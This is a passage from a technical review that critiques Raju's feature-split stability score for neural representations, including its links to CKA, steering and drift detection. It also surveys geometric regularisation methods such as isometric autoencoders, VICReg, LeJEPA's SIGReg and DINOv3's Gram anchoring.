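For Raju's five hidden variables in 64 coordinates, this gives 0.86, close to the 0.903 he measured. With 1,000 coordinates, a participation ratio of 25 gives 0.95 and a ratio of 400 gives 0.43. If the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, P = d and the score is zero. Raju simulated data like this with 256 coordinates and got −0.001.

If we include every coordinate of that cloud ten times, d grows tenfold while P stays the same, and the score rises from 0 to 9/11, or about 0.8. The copies add no information and change no cosine distance in the full representation. So a low score may mean that the coordinates are full of noise, or that each one carries different information, which is an efficient use of them.

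The residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm has no fixed orientation, so two language models that compute exactly the same function could score 0.9 and 0. The same applies to an image network's last representation before a linear classifier. Raju accepts that his scores are not properties of the manifold itself. He recommends them for work that depends on the native coordinates, such as pruning, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and probes restricted to some of the neurons.

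### Is this different from similarity?

To compare feature-split stability with similarity, Raju altered representations of text, images, sound, video, proteins, single cells and brain activity in standard ways, producing 2,463 configurations. For each configuration, he computed the stability score and the average debiased CKA between that configuration and three reference versions of the same representation. Over all configurations, the rank correlation between stability and CKA was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.03.

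This average conceals strong relationships in opposite directions.

| Alteration | Configurations | Correlation between stability and CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset of coordinates | 201 | 0.92 |
| Random projection | 395 | 0.89 |
| Coordinates with the highest variance | 287 | 0.62 |
| Added noise | 395 | 0.58 |
| Rescaling | 158 | 0.34 |
| None | 79 | 0.31 |
| Principal components | 948 | −0.47 |

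The correlation is positive in every row except the last. Principal components make up 38% of the configurations, so the overall correlation would have been clearly above zero with fewer of them. The overall correlation reflects the mix of alterations that Raju chose, and none of the references was another network.

When Raju reduced the representations of 15 image models to 64 principal components, the average score fell from 0.62 to −0.11, and the score was negative in all 30 tests. The reduction rotates each representation into its principal axes. In the simulated example, this rotation alone brought the score to about zero, although no detail was lost. The January 2026 version of the paper attributed the negative scores to the loss of fine structure in the manifold, which CKA overlooks, but that cannot be the main reason.

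A deletion experiment has a similar problem. Raju built a representation with singular values proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, then removed the strongest principal components one by one while keeping the original coordinates. After the first removal, CKA with the original fell from 1 to 0.27, while stability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. After 30 removals, CKA was 0.003 and stability was 0.31. The January version described this as a collapse of the similarity measures and said that stability remained sensitive to fine structure.

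CKA should fall here, because the altered representation no longer resembles the original. The singular values predict the size of the fall. CKA in this case equals the square root of the share of squared variance that remains, which is 7.6% after the first removal, so CKA should be 0.28. Stability compares the two halves of whatever remains, so it barely changes when the main direction is removed. The revised paper accepts that the two metrics measure different things and no longer treats their divergence as a failure of CKA.

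### Stability in 170 image models

Raju's largest benchmark tests 170 pretrained image models from 36 families on six datasets. He compared each model's stability with its LogME score, which uses a dataset's labels to estimate how well the model's representation will transfer to that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the DINOv2 family ranked second of 36 for transfer and last for stability. The result for its largest model, DINOv2-giant, depends heavily on the images.

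| Dataset | Transfer rank of 170 | Stability score | Stability rank of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 6 | 0.41 | 160 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 3 | 0.32 | 158 |
| Flowers-102 | 3 | 0.15 | 168 |
| DTD (textures) | 30 | 0.50 | 129 |
| Oxford Pets | 30 | 0.57 | 141 |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 16 | 0.99 | 4 |

Raju notes that DINOv2 has the highest participation ratio in the benchmark and concludes that its low stability cannot be due to low dimensionality. High dimensionality is a more natural explanation. By the formula above, a representation that spreads its variance over many directions scores lower than one of the same width that uses few. So DINOv2 may score low because its coordinates are less redundant, which would not be a defect. The high score on EuroSAT would fit this explanation if satellite images vary in fewer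 directions.

DINOv3, the next generation, was substantially more stable and still transferred well. Its training adds Gram anchoring, which acts on the Gram matrix, but Raju does not credit the gain to this method because DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in other ways. Models trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, scored higher than self-supervised models on all six datasets (0.80 against 0.67 on CIFAR-10, for example), though the two groups also differ in data and architecture.

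A controlled experiment gives better evidence that training affects the stability score. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift by up to a chosen radius in a harmful direction. Raju trained the image network ResNet-18 with six radii and 15 random seeds per radius, changing nothing else. On CIFAR-10, stability rose from 0.806 without SAM to 0.872 at radii of 0.05 and 0.1, then fell to 0.851 at 0.2. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.805 to 0.822. At the best radius, stability was higher than without SAM for every seed on both datasets.

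Raju also reports that CKA with the ordinary network fell while stability rose, and takes this as further evidence that the two are distinct. However, the fall starts from 1, which is the CKA of the ordinary network with itself. On CIFAR-100, CKA was already 0.772 at the smallest radius, 0.01, and stayed between 0.765 and 0.777 at all larger radii. Two ordinary training runs might differ by as much, so the fall may have little to do with SAM. Comparing ordinary runs with different seeds would settle this.

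### Does a high score predict anything useful?

Raju found no consistent link between the score and robustness to damaged inputs, such as blurred or noisy pictures, and advises against using the score as a general measure of robustness.

He had more success with probes, where the connection is more direct. For each model and dataset, he chose a random half of the coordinates 100 times, trained a linear probe on each selection and recorded its accuracy. If the choice of coordinates matters little, the 100 accuracies should be close together. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the standard deviation of these accuracies, so a negative value means that higher scores go with steadier probes. In the last two columns, the correlation for each measure controls for the other.

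| Dataset | Stability alone | Stability, controlling for LogME | LogME, controlling for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.34 | −0.51 | −0.86 |
| DTD | −0.41 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| EuroSAT | −0.69 | −0.45 | −0.72 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.38 | 0.09 | −0.83 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.71 |

With task alignment (measured by LogME) held constant, more stable models had steadier probes on five of the six datasets. Task alignment was the stronger predictor of probe steadiness on all six, so someone who plans to probe subsets of neurons should first check how well the representation separates the labels.

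The remaining link may partly reflect width. The formula gives a wider layer a higher score at the same participation ratio, and a random half of a wide layer is also less likely to miss something important. When Raju controlled for the probes' average accuracy instead of LogME, the correlation was negative on all six datasets, but not significant on Flowers-102 and Oxford Pets.

### From the January version to the revised one

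The revised paper claims much less than the January version.

| Subject | January 2026 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine structure | Stability captures structure that similarity measures miss | Stability measures agreement between sets of coordinates |
| Transfer | Training for transfer reduces stability | There is no general trade-off, though DINOv2 combines strong transfer with low stability |
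| Architecture | Hierarchical image networks are more stable on five of six datasets | The advantage is significant on one of six |
| Steering | Stability predicts which models one can steer | The study does not test steering |
| Biology | Stability is a fundamental property of robust representation | One can compute the score on biological data |

The claim about transfer changed with the data. On Oxford Pets, the January version reported a correlation of −0.44 between stability and LogME across 94 models. With 170 models, the trend across families on the same dataset was nearly flat, and the overall between-family correlation was 0.21, which was not significant.

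Hierarchical networks process an image at several scales, while columnar ones keep a single scale. On Oxford Pets, the columnar networks were more stable, averaging 0.74 against 0.67. Raju describes his tests as two-sided but reports a p-value of 1.000 for this difference, which suggests that he tested only for an advantage of hierarchical networks. With about 80 models in each group, a two-sided test would probably have found the columnar networks significantly more stable.

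### Predicting steering from labels

The steering claim did not disappear with the revision. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, argues that stability scores can predict before deployment whether a model will accept steering, and detect afterwards whether its representations have changed. For steering, he introduces four scores that use labels:

- Label alignment is the rank correlation between the cosine dissimilarity matrix and a table with 0 for pairs that share a label and a positive constant for all other pairs.
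- The variance ratio is the share of the total variance that lies between the class averages.
- The class separation ratio divides the average distance between inputs of different classes by the average distance within a class.
- Discriminant stability finds the direction that best separates the classes, finds it again on random subsamples, and averages the absolute cosines between the results.

The main results use label alignment, which is representational similarity analysis with a table of labels in place of a second network, so it measures task alignment. Raju interprets it as the reliability of class structure under perturbation, but its formula contains no perturbation. Of the four measures, only discriminant stability tests whether a result persists when the data change.

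Raju tested sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector, on three tasks. Two involve classifying sentences as positive or negative, one with sentences built from templates and the other with real sentences from the SST-2 dataset. The third, MNLI, involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each model, he trained a linear probe, shifted the embeddings along the probe's direction by various amounts, and recorded the largest drop in the probe's accuracy. He computed the predictors on separate sentences. The table shows their rank correlations with this drop.

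| Predictor | Template sentences (69 models) | SST-2 (35 models) | MNLI (35 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alignment | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Feature-split stability | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The Fisher discriminant is a classical measure of the gap between class averages relative to the spread within classes. It predicted the drop nearly as well as label alignment, and on SST-2 the Procrustes score did slightly better than either. With the Fisher discriminant and another measure of class separation held constant, label alignment still had correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 with the drop, so it adds some predictive information beyond them. Feature-split stability failed to predict the drop on both real datasets, and after the same controls its correlation was at most 0.10 on all three tasks.

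Measuring steerability by the drop in probe accuracy may favour measures of class separation. Suppose half the sentences are positive and a shift pushes every sentence to one side of the probe's boundary. Accuracy falls to 50%, so a probe that started at 95% loses 45 percentage points, and one that started at 70% loses only 20. The second model would count as harder to steer, even though the shift put every sentence on the same side in both models. A fairer test would control for initial accuracy or count how many sentences changed sides.

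The experiment also measures only how a probe responds to a shift in sentence embeddings, not whether such a shift changes what a chatbot writes. On MNLI, moving along the probe's direction reduced accuracy only 1.3 times as much as moving in a random direction, so there was little control to predict. Raju lists the hidden states of text-generating models as the next step.

### Detecting drift

For monitoring, *The Geometric Canary* compares a language model before and after a change. Raju measured 23 pairs of models, nearly all of them a base model and its version trained to follow instructions, on 200 prompts each. His drift score is

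drift = 1 − ρ( D(base), D(tuned) )

where both dissimilarity matrices use all the coordinates. This is ordinary representational similarity analysis between two models, and no step splits the coordinates. Raju attributes the score's advantage over CKA to its sensitivity to rotation, but cosine distances do not change under rotation either. If tuning did nothing except rotate the representation, both measures would report zero drift. Whatever explains the difference between them, it is not coordinate dependence.

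Average drift was 25.1% by Raju's score and 12.9% by CKA. Raju describes this as nearly twice the sensitivity, but the percentages are on different scales, so their ratio doesn't show which measure is more sensitive. If we replaced 1 − CKA with the angle whose cosine is the CKA, a drift of 12.9% would become 29 degrees, or 33% of a right angle. CKA would then seem more sensitive than Raju's score, although it would rank all the models as before.

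His noise experiment shows how much of the gap comes from the scales. When he added random noise to 16 language models, the score was again about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high as 1 − CKA at nearly every noise level (0.119 against 0.074 at a noise level of 0.1, and 0.716 against 0.430 at 0.5). The ratio of 1.96 after instruction tuning is only somewhat higher, but the Llama models' ratio of 5.2 is too large for the scales to explain. Since CKA mostly reflects high-variance directions, tuning may have changed Llama mainly in lower-variance ones.

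Some of the drift may not come from instruction tuning. Raju wrapped the prompts in a chat template, the standard text that marks the turns of a conversation, for every model that came with one. If a tuned model has a template and its base model does not, the two receive different text. One pair, Pythia-1B and Pythia-1B-deduped, involves no instruction tuning. Both are base models, trained separately on two versions of the same data, and their drift was 10.6%, the second lowest of any pair. It would be surprising if instruction tuning usually changed a model more than training it again from scratch.

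The claim that Raju's score warns earlier than CKA also depends on the two measures' scales. Raju added increasing noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and raised an alarm when a measure passed 5%. His score passed 5% first in 19 models and tied with CKA in the other seven. But a measure that gives higher values will pass any common threshold sooner. At a noise level of 0.1, his score averaged 5.4% and CKA averaged 3.9%, so a threshold of about 4% for CKA would have removed most of the lead.

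Among models that had lost less than 1% accuracy, Procrustes distance gave false alarms in 44% of cases, compared with 7.3% for both CKA and Raju's score. Procrustes gives higher values for small changes, so it needs a higher threshold. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a measure gives a higher value to a random positive case than to a random negative one, and it was 0.990 for Raju's score, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, Raju's score still had a modest advantage over Procrustes, catching 90.2% of the positive cases compared with 85.4%.

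All three measures predicted lost accuracy about equally well. In the 26 sentence-embedding models, their rank correlations with lost accuracy were 0.937 for CKA, 0.935 for Procrustes and 0.927 for Raju's score. In 15 language models, they were 0.912, 0.903 and 0.915. High correlations are easy to get in this test because stronger noise both increases every distance measure and lowers accuracy, so the noise level itself would also have been a good predictor. A harder test would use changes that move the representation equally far but lower accuracy by different amounts.

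### Follow-up studies on brains

All the experiments on feature-split stability described so far are Raju's own. Two further papers apply the idea to brain recordings, but they are also his, so they are not independent replications.

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability of Neural Population Codes*, uses the name Shesha for a different quantity. He splits the trials into odd and even halves and keeps every neuron in both. This tests whether the distances persist when the data are resampled, not when coordinates are removed. Across 229 recordings from mice, the score correlated at 0.18 with how closely neural activity tracked correct choices, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

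The other study, *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (Raju, 2026), does split the neurons. It compares chickadees, which hide food in thousands of places, with zebra finches, which do not. In the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, the average score was 0.245 for chickadees and 0.166 for finches. The difference remained when Raju reduced the chickadee recordings to six neurons, the median for finches (p = 0.025), although each half then contains only three neurons. The coordinates are less arbitrary here than in a transformer's residual stream, because each one is a physical cell that can die or drop out of a recording.

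## What does regularisation do to the geometry?

Researchers can add most geometric measures to the loss as penalties. Training then optimises the measure directly, so a better score on it is expected. Predictions and interpretability may also improve, but the evidence is mixed.

### Making an encoder less sensitive

Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, added the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to an autoencoder's loss:

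reconstruction error + α‖J(x)‖²

Reconstruction requires a different code for each point on the data manifold, so the encoder has to stay sensitive along the manifold. Reconstruction doesn't require sensitivity in other directions, so the penalty mostly removes it there. Rifai and colleagues observed this pattern and found that classifiers initialised with the learned features made fewer errors than those initialised by other methods of the time.

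If the encoder is a single layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs h lie between 0 and 1, the penalty has a closed form, which *Reconstruction of Hidden Representation for Robust Feature Extraction* (2017) gives as

‖J(x)‖² = Σⱼ (hⱼ(1 − hⱼ))² Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ²

where Wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to unit j. This costs little more than running the encoder. A unit with weights 3 and 4 contributes 0.25² × 25 = 1.56 when its output is 0.5, but only 0.002 when its output is 0.99. The encoder can therefore lower the penalty by pushing its units towards 0 or 1, where they hardly respond to anything, without reducing its weights. *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (2018) contrasts this with a linear encoder, where the Jacobian is the weight matrix itself and the penalty is ordinary weight decay.

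A linear encoder can also divide all its codes by 10 while the decoder multiplies them by 10. This reduces the penalty a hundredfold without changing the reconstructions or the shape of the latent space. Forcing the decoder to reuse the encoder's weights prevents this.

For deeper encoders, software has to estimate the norm from random directions and then differentiate the estimate with respect to the weights, which requires another backward pass through the network.

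Spectral normalisation limits sensitivity without adding a penalty to the loss. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, estimated by power iteration, so that no linear layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the nonlinearities don't increase distances either, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and it may be far lower. For example, after normalisation, the layers diag(3, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 3) together shrink every input to a thirtieth of its length. The limit also doesn't prevent collapse, since a constant encoder satisfies it.

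### Preserving distances

An isometry penalty also stops a map from shrinking distances. It pushes the pullback metric JᵀJ of the decoder towards the identity matrix, so that a small step in the latent space produces an equally long step in the output. Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman (2020), in *Isometric Autoencoders*, use the penalty

average of (‖Ju‖ − 1)²

over latent codes and random unit vectors u. If ‖Ju‖ is 1 in every direction, all singular values of J are 1. A matching term for the encoder encourages it to send each point to the code of the nearest point on the learned manifold.

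They tested this on three surfaces in ordinary space. After training, they laid a grid of triangles over the latent plane, decoded it, and divided the length of each decoded edge by its length in the latent plane. The table shows the standard deviation of these ratios after scaling them to average 1, so a perfect isometry would score 0.

| Surface | Isometric | Contractive | Contractive, shared weights | No penalty |
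|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped sheet | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.85 |
| Swiss roll | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| Open sphere | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.29 |

The isometric autoencoder did worst on the sphere, as expected, because a sphere has intrinsic curvature and the two bent sheets do not. On a sphere of radius 1, the points at distance 1 from the pole form a circle with a circumference of 2π sin 1, or 5.29. On a flat map that preserved all distances, they would lie on a circle of radius 1, whose circumference is 6.28. Any smooth flat map of the sphere therefore has to change some distances.

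Gropp and colleagues nevertheless argue that requiring an isometry does not limit what a decoder can represent. They cite the Nash–Kuiper theorem, which implies that a flat sheet with enough fine wrinkles can approximate a sphere as closely as we like. But a learned manifold should be smooth, so *Convergent autoencoder approximation of low bending and low distortion manifold embeddings* (Braunsmann, Rajković and colleagues, 2024) adds a bending penalty. For two nearby inputs, the penalty takes the midpoint of the shortest path between them on the data manifold and compares its code with the average of the two inputs' codes.

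On the evenly spaced weekday circle, the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday along the loop is Tuesday, but the straight-line midpoint is 0.38 away from Tuesday. A closed loop always bends somewhere, so the penalty can reduce the bending but not remove it. The method also requires knowing distances and midpoints on the data manifold in advance. Braunsmann and colleagues knew these because they generated their own images, such as the shadows of a sundial under a light moving over a hemisphere.

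### Letting the scale vary

Strict isometry also fixes the scale of the latent space, which is rarely important. The relaxed distortion measure that Lee describes leaves it free. If λᵢ(z) are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ at code z and λ̄ is their average over all codes, the penalty is

average over z of Σᵢ (1 − λᵢ(z)/λ̄)²

The penalty is zero if the decoder stretches all directions by the same factor everywhere. A decoder with the Jacobian diag(2.12, 2.12) at every code has a penalty of 0, while one with diag(3, 0.1) at every code has a penalty of 1.99. Random vectors are again enough to estimate the penalty, because the sums of the eigenvalues and of their squares are traces.

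A conformal penalty is weaker still. It compares each eigenvalue with the average at the same code, so the stretch may vary from place to place as long as it is equal in all directions. Curved surfaces can also meet this condition, as the Mercator projection shows. *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization* (Couéraud, Sunkara and Schütte, 2025) compares the conformal penalty with two isometry penalties. The local one acts on JᵀJ, while the global one compares distances between all pairs of codes with distances between their decoded outputs.

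The table gives the average condition number of the decoder's Jacobian over the latent space, for the Swiss roll and for CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. The condition number is the Jacobian's largest singular value divided by its smallest. A value of 1 means the decoder stretches the latent space equally in all directions.

| Penalty | Swiss roll | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.91 |
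| Global isometry | 4.22 | 33.84 |
| Local isometry | 1.99 | 2.06 |
| Conformal | 2.05 | 1.74 |

Global isometry made the decoder much worse on both datasets. Each face consists of 3,072 numbers and each code of two, and no layout on a plane can preserve all the distances between thousands of faces. Couéraud and colleagues state that local isometry and the conformal penalty both beat the unpenalised autoencoder on CelebA, but their figures show this only for the conformal penalty.

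The smaller differences may be noise, because each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs gave different values. A good condition number doesn't mean the decoder has learned the right surface. The faces were very hard to reconstruct from two numbers under any penalty.

### Preserving pieces and loops

A topological penalty is meant to preserve the number of pieces and holes rather than all distances. The usual tool is persistent homology, which links all points closer than a threshold ε and records how the pieces and holes change as ε grows. The seven evenly spaced weekdays start as seven separate pieces. At ε = 0.87, neighbouring days join into a loop. At ε = 1.95, links between days three places apart fill the loop in.

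Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Latent Manifold Reconstruction and Representation with Topological and Geometrical Regularization*, use a penalty that picks out the pairs of points whose links cause such events. It then compares their distances before and after encoding:

½‖A[π] − B[π]‖² + ½‖B[ρ] − A[ρ]‖²

Here A is the table of distances between data points, B is the table of distances between their codes, and π and ρ are the pairs that matter in A and B, respectively.

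Despite its name, the penalty depends on more than topology. Halving all the codes preserves every piece and loop but changes the selected distances, so the penalty rises. The penalty can also be zero when the topology has changed. If it tracks only the pieces, the selected pairs are the six links of a minimum spanning tree on the seven days. Cutting the weekday loop between Sunday and Monday and laying it out as a straight line with the same gaps removes the loop but leaves all six lengths unchanged, so the penalty is zero. A version that also tracks loops would detect the change, because the pair of days that fills in the loop is 1.95 apart on the circle and at least 2.60 apart on the line.

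Wang and Zhou found that a topological autoencoder kept the overall shape of a Swiss roll and of a model mammoth but folded both surfaces over themselves. They therefore combined the topological penalty with relaxed distortion and a layer that first moves noisy points towards the manifold. The best weighting of these penalties is not obvious in advance. With the reconstruction error's weight fixed at 1, they weighted the geometric penalty at 5 on the Swiss roll and 0.01 on another dataset.

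### Spreading out the coordinates

VICReg and Barlow Twins both compare two altered views of each image, and prevent collapse with penalties on the statistics of a whole batch. Let C be the covariance matrix of a batch of vectors with d coordinates. VICReg adds the terms

average over j of max(0, 1 − √Cⱼⱼ) and (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ² over i ≠ j

VICReg's variance term keeps the standard deviation of every coordinate at about 1 or more, and its covariance term discourages correlated coordinates. For two coordinates with variance 1 and covariance 0.8, the variance term is 0 and the covariance term is 0.64. Barlow Twins instead computes the correlations between the coordinates of one view and those of the other, and pushes this matrix towards the identity. The covariance and correlation matrices grow with the square of the number of coordinates, so with 8,192 coordinates each has about 67 million entries.

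Chung and Kim argue that such terms also shape the encoder's Jacobian. Suppose an alteration adds a small change δ to an image x, with mean zero and covariance Σ. The new vector is z′ ≈ z + Jδ, so the altered copies of this one image have the covariance

Cov(z′ | x) ≈ JΣJᵀ

If the changes are equally likely in all directions, decorrelating the coordinates of z′ discourages the rows of J from pointing the same way. They use this to explain the high effective ranks of Barlow Twins and VICReg.

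But both methods compute their statistics over many images. The covariance of a batch is about Cov(z) plus the average of JΣJᵀ, and Cov(z), which reflects differences between images, usually dominates. In Barlow Twins, the two views are altered independently, so JΣJᵀ averages out of the covariance between them and only Cov(z) remains. Both methods also compute these statistics on the output of a few extra layers that users normally discard after training.

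The Jacobian more directly affects the term that pulls the two views together. The average squared distance between z′ and z″ is about 2 tr(JΣJᵀ), which is a contractive penalty restricted to the chosen alterations. But many other methods share this term, so the derivation does not fully explain why these two encoders stand out.

### Aiming for an isotropic Gaussian

A cloud of representations with equal variance in every direction and no correlations can still have many shapes. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) specify the whole distribution in *LeJEPA*. They argue that representations should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud in which the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, because nobody knows in advance which tasks the encoder will be used for.

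Their first lemma concerns linear probes trained with a weight penalty of strength λ. Such a probe recovers a share v/(v + λ) of a signal carried by a direction with variance v. With λ = 0.1, it recovers 91% of each signal if two directions both have variance 1. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, it recovers 95% of the signal in the first direction and 50% of the signal in the second. Unequal variances therefore always harm some task but help another, and the tasks people care about may depend mostly on the high-variance directions.

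The second lemma shows that unequal variances make the weights of an unpenalised linear probe less certain. The probe's predictions stay the same under any invertible linear map of the representation, so this uncertainty matters less than it seems. For nearest-neighbour and kernel probes, a further theorem shows that the isotropic Gaussian is the only distribution that minimises bias, given a fixed total variance and some regularity conditions.

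LeJEPA adds a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the distribution of the learned vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian. SIGReg projects the vectors of a batch onto random directions and compares each set of projections with a standard normal distribution. If all one-dimensional projections of a distribution are standard normal, the full distribution is an isotropic Gaussian.

At ordinary batch sizes, the SIGReg test is too weak to guarantee isotropic features. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, confined batches of 256 vectors to a 48-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. Every batch passed at the 5% level, with a lower SIGReg value than any of 1,000 batches drawn from an isotropic Gaussian. When the vectors were confined to 32 dimensions, 90% of batches still passed.

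The missing dimensions are hard to detect in a batch of 256 because their effect on the variance of the projections is only slightly larger than the sampling error. In a cloud that uses r of d dimensions equally, this variance differs from one direction to another, and the differences have a variance of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), which is 0.010 for r = 48 and d = 64. Estimating a variance from 256 samples produces an error with a variance of about 2/256, or 0.008. Using more directions does not help, but a batch of 1,024 lowers the variance of the sampling error to 0.002, and the test then rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

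These batches were artificial, but the encoders that Das and Chaudhari trained with LeJEPA also had a participation ratio far below the number of coordinates. They then tried penalties that enforce the target more strictly. In an isotropic Gaussian, vector lengths have a known distribution, directions are spread evenly, and length is independent of direction. The table shows results averaged over three runs on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

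| Penalty | Probe accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Lengths, directions and independence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Lengths and directions only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

Enforcing all three conditions made length and direction most nearly independent, but dropping the third gave the best accuracy. Das and Chaudhari attribute this to a conflict with the term that pulls views together. If all views of an image have length ρ and their directions disagree by D, the image adds ρ²D to that term. Suppose one image has a disagreement of 0.1 and a more ambiguous one has 0.4, and one must have length 1 and the other length 2. Giving the ambiguous image the shorter length adds 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 to the term, while the reverse adds 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.7. Training therefore shortens the vectors of ambiguous images, and an independence penalty counteracts this.

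### Holding similarities to an earlier checkpoint

Gram anchoring, which Meta introduced with the image encoder DINOv3 in 2025, has no ideal shape as its target. During long training runs, DINOv3's researchers saw classification improve while the vectors for individual patches of an image became less useful for tasks such as outlining objects. They therefore saved an earlier version of the network, whose patch vectors were still good, and added the penalty

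‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖²

The rows of X are the current network's vectors for the patches of one image, scaled to length 1, and the rows of Y are the corresponding vectors from the earlier network. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel squares has 196 patches, and so 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairwise similarities. The main extra computation is running the earlier network.

The penalty leaves the vectors free to rotate. Meta reported better results on tasks that depend on patches. But the penalty treats the earlier checkpoint's similarities as correct, so it also preserves that checkpoint's mistakes. If the checkpoint placed the patches of a dog's legs too close to those of a table's legs, correcting this later would increase the penalty.

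### Better geometry, worse forecasts

*On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (Osipov, 2026) reports a case where penalties achieved their geometric aim but made the final result worse. Osipov simulated a substance that flows, spreads and reacts on a square. An autoencoder compressed each snapshot from 1,024 numbers to 16, and a second network learned how the codes change over time. Starting from one snapshot, this network predicted a series of codes, which the decoder turned back into snapshots.

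When the decoder turns a predicted code into a snapshot, it multiplies any error in the code by at most its Lipschitz constant, so a less sensitive decoder should help. Osipov tried an isometry penalty, a gain penalty much like that of Gropp and colleagues, and a penalty on the decoder's curvature. He also tried a Stiefel projection, which replaces the weights A of the decoder's first layer with A(AᵀA)^(−1/2) after each training step, setting all of that layer's singular values to 1. For a fair comparison, he stopped training each autoencoder as soon as it reached the same reconstruction error.

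| Method | Decoder gain | Error in the codes | Gain × error | Condition number of the dynamics | Change in average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.38 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 145 | – |
| Stiefel projection | 4.43 | 0.99 | 4.4 | 124 | −0.005 |
| Curvature penalty | 1.57 | 3.43 | 5.4 | 317 | +0.024 |
| Gain penalty | 1.02 | 4.22 | 4.3 | 424 | +0.028 |
| Isometry penalty | 1.00 | 4.07 | 4.1 | 407 | +0.028 |

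The isometry penalty brought the gain almost exactly to its target of 1, yet forecasts got worse. Osipov concludes that the penalties produced a latent geometry in which the dynamics are harder to learn, and cites the larger errors in the codes as part of his evidence. Most of that increase comes from a change of scale. The decoder must still produce the same range of snapshots, so if its gain falls by a factor of 3.4, the codes must move about 3.4 times farther apart, and their errors grow in proportion. The product of gain and error hardly changed under the isometry penalty.

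The condition number of the learned dynamics is better evidence, since uniform rescaling does not affect it. But the second network had the same starting weights and the same number of training epochs in every case, and codes spread over a wider range may take longer to fit. Dividing all codes by a constant before training that network would show how much of the harm comes from scale. The results also come from one simulated equation and only two autoencoders per method, although Osipov trained 16 dynamics networks for each.

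### Are regularised spaces easier to interpret?

Advocates of geometric penalties often describe the resulting spaces as more meaningful, but they test different things. Braunsmann and colleagues tested interpolation by decoding points along the straight line between two codes, and got plausible images as long as the codes were not too far apart. This supports interpolating in straight lines over short distances, but does not show that any single coordinate has a meaning.

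Gropp and colleagues, as well as Wang and Zhou, also plot their two-dimensional layouts. Readers can judge these plots by eye because they know what an unrolled Swiss roll should look like. They cannot judge a plot of a language model's representations this way, because no one knows the correct layout.

The encoder that Das and Chaudhari trained without the independence penalty had higher probe accuracy, although its geometry was less tidy. The lengths of its vectors also served as a confidence score and helped to detect images unlike the training data, without any labels. In an exact isotropic Gaussian, the length of a vector would be unrelated to what its direction represents.

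The most ambitious claim is that a penalty can make each coordinate correspond to one real factor, such as the angle of a head or the brightness of the light. Researchers call this disentanglement. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that a method that sees only unlabelled examples cannot achieve it without built-in assumptions about the model or the data.

Suppose the angle a and the brightness b are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Define

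u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Then u and v are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first converts u and v back to a and b produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. No amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is real, even though changing u alone alters both the angle and the brightness. For other independent distributions, one can convert each factor to a normal one, mix them in this way, and convert back.

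Neither an isotropic Gaussian target nor an isometry penalty can determine the orientation of the latent axes. The Gaussian is the same in every direction. Gropp and colleagues show that all isometric decoders of the same manifold agree up to a rigid motion, so the penalty fixes distances but not rotation.

The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice, since every network and dataset has structure that favours certain solutions. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models. They found no reliable way to pick out the disentangled models without labels, and random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. A few labelled examples, or pairs of pictures known to differ in only one factor, can supply the information missing from unlabelled data.

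### When the score was part of the loss

Passing a geometric test is evidence of a good representation only if a bad one would probably have failed. Suppose 90% of good encoders and 10% of collapsed ones pass a test. A pass then multiplies by nine the odds that an encoder is good rather than collapsed. If someone trains all the encoders to pass, and 95% of the good ones and 85% of the collapsed ones do, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

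The low-rank batches of Das and Chaudhari show how this happens. Minimising SIGReg produced arrangements that exploit the weakness of the test, so their missing dimensions were harder to detect than those of an unoptimised batch. They even scored better than true Gaussian samples, and a score better than the target distribution would produce should arouse suspicion.

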